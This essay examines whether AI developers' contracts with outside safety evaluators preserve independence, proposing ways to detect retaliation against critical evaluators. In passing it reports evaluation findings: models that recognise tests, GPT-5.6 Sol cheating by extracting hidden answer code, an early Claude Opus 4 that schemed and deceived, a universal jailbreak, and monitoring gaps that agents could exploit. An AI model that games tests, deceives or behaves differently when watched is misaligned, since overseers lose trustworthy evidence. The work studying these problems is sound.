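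Goodfire's researchers will instead study the internal activity of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company can't buy its audit firm and keep it as its auditor. An AI developer, however, seems able to end an evaluator's independence by buying it, and the prospect of a sale could matter more to a startup's investors than any fee.

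Short pilots make renewal an issue sooner. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot ends in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while it negotiates the next stage. That timing would give OpenAI a great deal of influence over the report, even if nobody at either organization intends it. Finalizing the second-stage agreement before Transluce shares its draft would remove much of the problem.

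OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people who will see unreleased models, but in such a small field, conflict of interest is a flexible reason for rejecting someone. Enron had to press its audit firm to remove Carl Bass, whereas a developer with a right of approval can keep a difficult person out before the work begins.

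Transluce will be able to use raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, from several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also review selected tests and a large number of records from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

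The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off rule makes people wait before they move between an assessor and its client. US law, for example, bars an audit firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked for the firm on the company's audit during the previous year.

People move between AI evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter he wrote with Korbak and Wang in October 2026 after OpenAI had fired all three. An evaluator hoping for a job at the client could soften a report as easily as one hoping for another contract, and a long enough wait before taking such a job would reduce that temptation. But a cool-off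 period that also kept evaluators from working with rival developers would make them more dependent on OpenAI.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It plans to document its working conditions according to the AEF-1 standard.

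Apollo has a similar arrangement. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it explains that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is better for the evaluator than the 2025 publication clause, which doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

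The limit will probably prevent the crudest interference, such as deleting a conclusion because it is embarrassing, but it protects the evidence less. Suppose Apollo finds that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage because it never checks some of the files that AI agents can edit. Which files it skips is confidential, and publishing that could help an attacker, so OpenAI could fairly ask Apollo to remove the explanation. Readers would then see only that the monitoring has a serious gap. A developer that wanted to weaken the report might ask for the same redaction.

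Redactions of this kind have already affected an evaluation of Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a METR report from early November on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development. In that report, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions left outsiders much less able to check METR's conclusions. Because METR was free to disclose the redactions, readers at least know that they are seeing only part of the evidence.

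Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the parties call attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a month, Apollo has to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken, but it would be fairer if OpenAI had a deadline for answering.

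The strictest limit is on internal-only models. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about them, even though it will have access to at least one. If the worst behavior it saw came from that model, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. The rule may not apply equally to all four evaluators, since Apollo plans a public report that covers the use of models inside OpenAI.

The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that Transluce describes as independent. Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee can see findings that the public can't, so a manager who wanted to suppress one would have to hide it from the board too. But the committee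 is part of the organization under assessment, and Transluce doesn't describe an outside arbitrator or any duty on the committee to publish its decisions.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Critics objected to the pilots as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what staff were worried about. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

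That last condition could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, because anyone with a serious concern would have to accept that the company would learn of the contact. The October firings may have strengthened this effect. One of the three employees fired, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and that abrupt dismissals like theirs weaken accountability to third parties. They also acknowledge that different versions of events are circulating, and they deny being the source of a press leak. Their letter isn't evidence that OpenAI fired them for helping evaluators. But a developer can make an evaluator's work much harder by replacing its main contact, even if the contract stays the same.

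OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks.

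Apollo had planned to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Records from one part of one model's training could allow at most a partial check of the first claim. Checking the third claim requires records of how OpenAI's staff and agents used the models. If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale seems correct that the access is insufficient to check these claims.

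Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may grant more later, and OpenAI may have good reasons to start small, such as security or demands on its engineers' time. Apollo had published no finding from the pilot when the dispute began, so OpenAI was not punishing a bad report. The dispute still shows something about bargaining power, because OpenAI could apparently narrow the work without ending the agreement, and Apollo responded by complaining in public.

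Apollo had apparently accepted weak terms from the start. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Meinke's complaint would have been risky under the 2025 confidentiality clause, which kept the agreement's terms secret. The right to complain publicly does not entitle Apollo to the data, but it gives OpenAI a stronger reason not to cut access.

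### Anthropic and the other developers

In October 2026 Anthropic made its own arrangement with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Its pledge of employee-level access is stronger than anything OpenAI has put into practice, but the OpenAI pilots show that detailed terms can weaken such a pledge. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

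Anthropic has different kinds of influence over METR and Accenture. METR mainly risks losing access. Losing the evaluation work would probably matter little to a company of Accenture's size, but damaging its separate business partnership with Anthropic might matter more. Any test of independence therefore has to cover the whole commercial relationship, because Accenture could pass one that covered only who paid for the evaluation and whether payment depended on the result.

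METR has some protection because it works with both companies, so neither can cut off all its access to frontier models. But secrets could also leak between the rivals through METR, which gives each company a reason to restrict what METR sees.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have all promised outside assessment under the White House accord, but no comparable terms from them appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an evaluator who worked for one of them could disclose a refused request or a cancelled engagement. OpenAI has published some of its contracts, which is partly why they are easier to criticize than its competitors'.

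### How these powers compare with dismissing an auditor

The table applies three conditions that strengthen a threat of replacement: many substitutes, easy switching and secrecy. Its entries are judgments based on the terms above.

| Assessor | Substitutes | Cost of switching for the client | Can the client switch quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed US company | Four large firms and many smaller ones | High, because a new firm has to learn the business | No; it must report the change and recent disagreements |
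| Evaluator testing a model before release | Several for hacking, fewer for biology or deception | Low, because each model is a new job | Mostly, under terms like OpenAI's in 2025 |
| Embedded evaluator | Very few | High, because of security checks and months of learning | Harder, since its role is public and it may be able to describe its conditions |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Probably many accounting and security firms | Low before the first audit, higher afterwards | Probably; the reported terms include no duty to explain a change |

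A developer could most easily replace an awkward evaluator in ordinary pre-release testing, where confidentiality protects the developer. The evaluator's main protection is its specialization, but a developer that can't find a substitute can still skip the test.

Embedded evaluators are harder to replace, but they are easier to restrict because their daily work depends on the developer's permission. An auditor that can't get the evidence it needs can refuse to give a clean opinion, and a listed company without one is in serious trouble with its regulator and lenders. By contrast, if Apollo reports that it was unable to assess a claim, OpenAI can still release its next model.

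A short agreement can also let a developer stop using an evaluator without dismissing it. Investors expect a company to keep its auditor from year to year, so a departure attracts attention. Transluce's pilot will end in January whether or not OpenAI likes the report. If the larger assessment planned for 2027 never takes place, OpenAI won't have dismissed anyone, and it could truthfully say that the pilot was completed as agreed.

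## How to detect switching from public documents

An outsider must rely on published documents to test whether developers are more likely to drop an evaluator after an unfavorable evaluation. Lennox could estimate what companies gained by changing auditors because he had thousands of audit opinions. Someone studying AI developers would have to build a data set by hand, and it would be small.

### One row for each developer, evaluator and release

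Each row of the dataset would cover one developer, one evaluator and one model release, such as OpenAI, METR and GPT-5. Once an evaluator has tested one of a developer's models, it should get a row for every later release by that developer, even if no document mentions the evaluator. Otherwise the data would show renewals but not the cases where a developer dropped an evaluator.

System cards are the obvious starting point, but developers write them, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that even widely used ones differ in the evaluations they include. The paper compared the evaluations that developers and third parties reported across 248 sources, such as websites, and is a precedent for applying one coding scheme to many reports.

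Evaluators' own lists help fill the gaps. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of 15 model evaluation reports, with 12 marked "Partnership" and three, all on Chinese models, marked "No company involvement". The list is also incomplete, with no entry for GPT-5.4, although OpenAI has published a discussion of METR's evaluation of that model.

Outsiders can compare a developer's survey answers over time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, sends developers a questionnaire for its safety index. Both the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), included six questions on outside testing before release, and the institute asked about it again in 2026. But some questions cover only the highest level of access and the longest testing period that any evaluator received.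 If a developer cut one evaluator's testing period from three weeks to one and left another's at three, its answer wouldn't change.

Transparency indexes score what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* awards a point on one item only if the developer names its outside evaluators, explains the terms and reveals any payments. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini named five organizations, but OpenAI had not disclosed the terms or payments. On another item, about parties contracted to evaluate risks, the report counted only two organizations from the same card. Anyone combining these sources must first decide what counts as an engagement.

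The table lists the fields that each row would need.

| Field | What to record | Most useful source |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Named, unnamed, absent or unknown | System card, survey |
| Timing | Before release, or afterwards with or without the developer's help | Evaluator's list |
| Scope | Risk areas, model versions, access to reasoning, weeks of testing | Evaluator's report |
| Terms | Payment, approval of publication, redactions, conflicts of interest | Evaluator's report, transparency index |
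| Finding | Adverse, mixed, favorable or unpublished | Evaluator's report |
| Developer's response | Fixed, disputed or none | System card, company blog |
| Next major release | Renewed, renewed in another form, narrowed, not renewed or unknown | All later documents |

For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists METR as testing for automated AI research, for a model's ability to copy itself and escape control, and for sabotage. It also notes that METR published its full report, though pre-release results needed OpenAI's approval. Three months later METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in partnership with OpenAI, so the outcome in this row is a renewal.

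Many rows would have blanks. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access, terms and conflicts of interest. If developers allowed these disclosures, an outsider could complete most of a row from a single report.

### What counts as an adverse finding

Much of this coding already exists. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning an empirical finding about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard according to frontier developers' own safety frameworks. A developer would find it hard to object to this standard because it comes from its own industry.

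The classification was made for a different purpose, though, and would need some changes. A developer may resent a finding that involves no hazard, such as a complaint that an evaluator had too little time, so coders should also record whether the developer would probably find a report unwelcome. Evaluators may have written some of the 449 reports without the developer's involvement, as METR did with its reports on DeepSeek's models, and in those cases there was no engagement to renew. Two people should code each report without knowing what happened to the evaluator afterwards, because a report can seem harsher to someone who knows that the developer dropped the evaluator.

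Three evaluations that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes would make good practice cases:

- The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. This is clearly adverse.
- Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. This is a mixed finding, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.
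- METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours. The lower figure suggests a less dangerous model, but the cheating is unwelcome news, so coders should score capability and behavior separately.

A developer may also reject a finding because it thinks the test was flawed. OpenAI's playbook lists many such flaws, including tasks that the model has seen in training, tasks that nobody could solve and tools that hold the model back. In one set of hacking tests, a tenfold increase in how much text the model could process improved its performance by up to 59%, so two honest evaluators who set different limits could reach different conclusions. Coders should record the dispute but still code the finding as adverse, because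 a developer that wanted to punish an evaluator would probably criticize its methods too.

### What counts as a renewal

Under the simplest rule, a developer renews an evaluator if it gives that evaluator access before its next major release. But developers and outsiders can disagree about which releases are major. Google told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that Gemini 3.1 Pro was not a "new" flagship model for the purposes of its safety framework, and that the last new flagship had been 3.0 Pro. An outsider should choose a definition of a major release before looking at the evaluators, then check whether the results change under the developer's definition.

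A developer can also continue with the same assessor under a different kind of arrangement. METR carried out an embedded assessment at Anthropic during a period, from April 2025 to September 2026, when its list has no report on a Claude model. From the list alone, this gap would look like a long series of non-renewals by Anthropic. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators could likewise continue a relationship without leading to an entry in any system card.

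When an assessor changes its name, it can look as if a developer has stopped using it. Pattern Labs, which tested GPT-5, is now called Irregular, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The data set should give each organization a permanent code.

To code whether an evaluator's scope has narrowed, an outsider should compare its successive engagements with the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Tight limits alone therefore don't suggest a penalty. The loss of something the evaluator previously had is more informative. OpenAI has said that METR and Apollo have both had access to models' reasoning since GPT-5. If it withdrew this access from one after a critical report but not from the other,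 the change should get its own row. If an evaluator gains time but loses a risk area, the change should be coded "mixed".

A move from a named tester to an unnamed one also needs its own code, since the old evaluator might still be testing for the developer. Some developers have never named their testers, so outsiders can't detect whether they switch. Google didn't name those who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside testing of Grok 4 without saying who did it. There may be sound reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a small organization from hackers while it holds a model without safeguards. It is more suspicious when a developer stops naming testers after a bad report, because it previously thought naming them was safe.

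### Innocent explanations

A developer can stop using a critical evaluator for reasons unrelated to the criticism. The table lists six, with the evidence that would distinguish each from retaliation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator lacked capacity | It turned down other developers at the same time | It tested a rival's model that month, or says it offered to do the work |
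| The developer's risk focus changed | Nobody tests the old risk area any more | Another evaluator now tests the same area |
| The release was minor | All evaluators skipped it and came back for the next major one | Only the critic was missing |
| The evaluator declined | It says so, and gives a reason unrelated to the developer | It says it wanted to continue |
| The evaluator had a security lapse | Other developers also suspended its access | Developers with similar rules kept working with it |
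| The evaluator had a conflict of interest | The conflict was new, and the developer applies the same rule to others | The developer knew of the conflict before the bad report and accepted it |

Developers have put some of these reasons in writing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, that lighter checks may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds, and that assessors must show they can handle sensitive access. These reasons are sensible, but a developer could use them to justify almost any departure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip outside assessment if its model is provably as safe as an existing one, or if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. An outsider could test a developer's use of the second exemption by asking the previous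 evaluator whether the developer invited it.

When an evaluator chooses to leave, coders should check why. Apollo has argued that tests of a finished model are insufficient and has been moving towards embedded work, so it might turn down an ordinary engagement without any dispute with the developer. But an evaluator might also decline because the developer has offered worse terms than before. Coders should record that as a departure over terms, since otherwise a developer could get rid of critics unnoticed by making them offers they were bound to refuse.

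A security lapse is the hardest explanation to check, because neither side has much reason to publicize it. An outsider could still check whether the evaluator kept its access at other developers, and whether the developer raised the problem before or after receiving the report. A developer might also use a real conflict of interest as an excuse to remove a critic. Evidence for an innocent explanation therefore makes retaliation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

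### How many cases a comparison needs

The figures in this and the next two subsections are invented. Suppose developers renew evaluators 80% of the time after ordinary reports and 50% of the time after adverse ones. A researcher wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the true rates are equal, and that has an 80% chance of detecting this 30-point difference. The number of cases needed in each group is about

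n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.5 and p is their average, 0.65. The top line is (1.32 + 0.54)², or about 3.46, and the bottom line is 0.09, so each group needs about 39 cases. A stricter correction for small samples raises this to about 45.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how strongly developers react to adverse reports. If the renewal rate after such reports were 30%, 15 cases per group would be enough, but at 70% the researcher would need 294 per group.

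Five developers with four evaluators each and two major releases a year would produce 40 rows a year. If ten of those contained adverse findings, collecting 39 such rows would take almost four years, and the contracts, evaluators and managers might all have changed by then. The rows also aren't independent. A developer that closes its testing program drops four evaluators in a single decision, so counting it as four cases exaggerates the evidence.

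After one year, the researcher might find that developers had renewed five of ten evaluators after adverse reports and eight of ten comparable evaluators after ordinary reports. This would fit the predicted pattern, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 35% of the time even if adverse findings had no effect. With samples this small, a year without a statistically significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that developers tolerate criticism. Graded measures, such as weeks of access, would make better use of a small sample than a yes-or-no record of renewal.

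### What one non-renewal is worth

Bayes' rule can deal with a single case. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer would retaliate against a particular adverse report. Non-renewal is 90% likely if it retaliates and 30% likely otherwise. If the evaluator then isn't renewed, the probability of retaliation is

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25%

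The developer is still three times as likely to be innocent as guilty, but the observer can check the innocent explanations that make up the 30%. Suppose these are lack of capacity (8 points), a changed risk focus (6), a minor release (6), an evaluator that declined (5), a conflict of interest (3) and a security lapse (2). If the release was clearly major and another evaluator took over the same risk area, this eliminates 12 points and raises the probability of retaliation to 36%. If the old evaluator also says that it had staff available and wanted to continue, this eliminates another 13 points and raises the probability to 67%.

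This assumes that checking an explanation never rules out real retaliation, which is only roughly true. The result also depends on the prior. After the same checks, an observer who started at 2% would reach only 27%, and one who started at 30% would reach 89%. Two careful people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a case was retaliation. They should still agree that the checks, which multiplied the odds by six, matter more than the non-renewal itself, which tripled them.

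### Reports that never appear

The largest gap in the data comes from reports that can't be published without the developer's approval. According to OpenAI's 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, results from its pre-release testing needed such approval. Adverse reports are likely to be overrepresented among the missing ones. The missing reports are also likely to involve evaluators that the developer dropped, because a developer willing to let a critic publish is probably more willing to invite the critic back.

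The table shows 100 hypothetical engagements. The developers renew critical assessors less often than other assessors (50% against 80%), but 20 of the adverse reports are never published.

| Reports | Evaluator renewed | Evaluator dropped | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favorable reports (all published) | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| All adverse reports | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Adverse reports that were published | 16 | 4 | 80% |
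| Adverse reports that never appeared | 4 | 16 | 20% |

An outsider who compares only published reports finds a renewal rate of 80% in both groups and wrongly concludes that developers don't punish criticism. More data of the same kind would only make the outsider more confident in that conclusion.

The outsider can put bounds on the error if they know that the 20 missing engagements happened, perhaps because a system card or survey answer named the evaluators, and which of those evaluators were renewed. Only the findings of the missing reports are then unknown. At one extreme, the 16 dropped evaluators all wrote adverse reports and the four renewed ones wrote favorable reports. The renewal rate would then be 44% after adverse reports (16 of 36) and 81% after favorable ones (52 of 64), a gap of 37 points. At the other extreme, the 16 dropped evaluators wrote favorable reports and the four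 renewed ones wrote adverse reports. The renewal rate would then be 83% after adverse reports and 63% after favorable ones, a gap of 20 points in the opposite direction.

That range is too wide to show even the direction of the effect. It shrinks if the outsider assumes that at least half of the missing reports were adverse, both among the evaluators who were renewed and among those who were dropped. The renewal rate is then between 8 and 33 percentage points lower after adverse reports. This conclusion depends on an assumption that readers can see and dispute. The bounds leave out chance variation, which would widen them.

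Outsiders can't do this calculation if they don't know that the 20 engagements took place, so a list of evaluators is valuable even without their results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, discusses an exit clause that would let a developer withhold adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review had occurred. The paper warns about this loss of information, but the disclosure would at least keep the case in the data set.

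This problem affects some reports less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without needing their approval. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so an outsider could code the findings with some confidence but could not always judge the strength of the evidence behind them.

### Which signals count most

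The possible signals differ greatly in strength. This ranking, from strongest to weakest, is a judgment based on how many innocent explanations each signal has.

1. **The evaluator says that the developer dropped it after a particular finding.** This can establish that the finding existed, that the developer had seen it and that the evaluator wanted to continue. Dates and correspondence make it much stronger. The evaluator has its own interests, and might blame its criticism for a contract it lost through poor work, so the developer's answer matters too. Confidentiality terms can prevent evaluators from speaking, so their silence is weak evidence of good treatment.
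2. **The developer replaces a critic with another evaluator in the same risk area, on terms that give the new one less access or less freedom to publish.** This largely rules out a changed focus or a minor release. The new terms matter because a developer with an ordinary complaint about quality would have no need to weaken them.
3. **An evaluator's report documents the loss of access that it had for an earlier model.** The evaluator is still there, so lack of capacity can't explain the change. New security rules could, particularly if they applied to every evaluator.
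4. **A critic disappears while the same developer's other evaluators stay.** This makes a cut to the whole program unlikely, but leaves reasons specific to the critic.
5. **A developer stops naming its testers, or says only that a review took place, soon after an adverse report.** The developer is hiding something, though it may be a detail that would help attackers.
6. **An evaluator that used to test models before release now tests them only afterwards, without the developer's help.** It evidently has the staff and interest to continue. It may have chosen independence, however, or the two sides may have failed to agree on a schedule.
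7. **An evaluator is missing from one system card.** It may have worked on the model and published elsewhere, joined an embedded project or skipped a single release. If 60% of past evaluators were missing from a typical card for such reasons, and 90% of those facing retaliation were, an absence would raise a 10% suspicion to only 14%.

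## What happened to evaluators after unfavorable findings

The table covers five relationships between an evaluator and a developer. None includes a documented case of the developer dropping the evaluator because of its findings. The developer usually returned to the evaluator within months, often offering more access. The dates are publication dates, which can be weeks or months after the work.

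| Evaluator and developer | Unfavorable finding | Next known engagement | What the sequence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI | April 2025: METR had little time to test o3 | August 2025: GPT-5, with access to the model's reasoning | Renewal with better access |
| METR and OpenAI | August 2025: GPT-5 sometimes seemed aware of being tested | November 2025: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Renewal after a mild finding |
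| METR and OpenAI | June 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other public models | July 2026: investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Renewal in a crisis |
| METR and OpenAI | August and October 2026: report on the break-in, then on gaps in internal monitoring | November 2026: embedded pilot | Renewal within limits that OpenAI set |
| METR and Anthropic | October 2025: doubts about the evidence in a risk report | March 2026: review of another risk report | Renewal |
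| METR and Anthropic | March and May 2026: weaknesses in internal monitoring, then inadequate evidence in a risk report | September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5; October 2026: employee-like access | Renewal with much deeper access |
| METR and Anthropic | November 2026: a risk report understated how much AI was speeding up research | None yet | Too early to tell |
| Apollo and Anthropic | May 2025: advice not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 | September 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Renewal, followed by an unclear gap |
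| Apollo and OpenAI | April 2026: GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting a test | Mid-2026: GPT-5.6; November 2026: embedded pilot | Renewal, followed by a dispute over access |
| UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI | April 2026: a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 | July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards off | Renewal |

### METR and OpenAI

METR's relationship with OpenAI is one of the longest in the field. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 in early 2023 and several more OpenAI models over the next two years. It often had little time to test, and received a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release in February 2025. In its April report on o3 and o4-mini, METR wrote that it had tested the models in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software, so they might be more capable than its results suggested.

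Four months later OpenAI had METR test GPT-5 and, for the first time, let it read the model's reasoning. METR said this gave it evidence it could not have obtained otherwise, including signs that the model was somewhat aware of being evaluated. METR evidently did not lose access over its complaint about o3. But the complaint was mild, and OpenAI could be happy with METR's overall conclusion about GPT-5.

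METR lists no report on an OpenAI model between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have dropped it as an evaluator. METR tested GPT-5.4 in that period, and OpenAI took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, based on an assessment that ran from February to March. METR lists no report on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card for that model names Apollo as an outside tester. METR may have skipped that release.

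In the next report, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in a test or using forbidden methods. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The cheating made it nearly impossible to say how capable the model was. METR usually measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research, and it did not think the model had reached the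 most serious risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

About a month later OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were to spend two days at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their first report to OpenAI raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back to clarify these and run more experiments. OpenAI invited them back again after their second report noted that the data were incomplete, and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. They spent six days there in total and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

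This is good evidence that OpenAI did not punish criticism during the investigation. But OpenAI also set the scope. It chose the dates and excluded earlier incidents that occurred during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its own investigation and planned remedies. A developer can share evidence freely about one part of an incident while keeping the evaluator away from another part that might embarrass it more.

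On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. The report describes the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, so the work may have begun before METR published its findings on the break-in and should not be counted as a renewal after them. The first engagement that clearly came after both reports is the November pilot. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring. This may be the best sign of tolerance in METR's history with OpenAI, because the company would be repeating an exercise that had already exposed gaps.

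### METR and Anthropic

Most of METR's recent work with Anthropic has been reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm that a model might do from inside the company. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

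Anthropic returned to METR for more work. It gave METR an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published reviews of the February version and a revised March version. Later in March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

METR (2026) published the most critical review of the first half of the year on 8 May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, but thought that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". METR expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

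In September, Anthropic had METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. This deepened the relationship five months after METR had called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

The criticism that attracted more attention came after METR gained the new access. On 5 November, three weeks after gaining it, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report and found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its research. METR was thus willing to publish an unwelcome conclusion when it had valuable access to lose. Because the access came before this criticism, the episode does not yet show how Anthropic treats critics. Anthropic's next risk report will be a better test, since outsiders can compare METR's access and freedom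 to publish with what it had in October.

Anthropic has also been adding evaluators. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Some of this overlaps with METR's work. Anthropic hasn't replaced anyone, but in a few years it could have a large substitute for METR that it helped build. If METR's role then shrank while Accenture's grew, counting Anthropic's evaluators would not reveal the change.

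### Apollo, Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo gave Anthropic the harshest advice in the table. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that it advised against releasing the model, either publicly or within the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's May 2025 system card, said it had since fixed a problem with that version, and released a later one. Apollo was again among the outside testers in the September system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

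The card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains no formal assessment by Apollo. According to Anthropic, Apollo received early versions of the model in late January and found no new serious concerns in preliminary tests. But the model often said it thought it was being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

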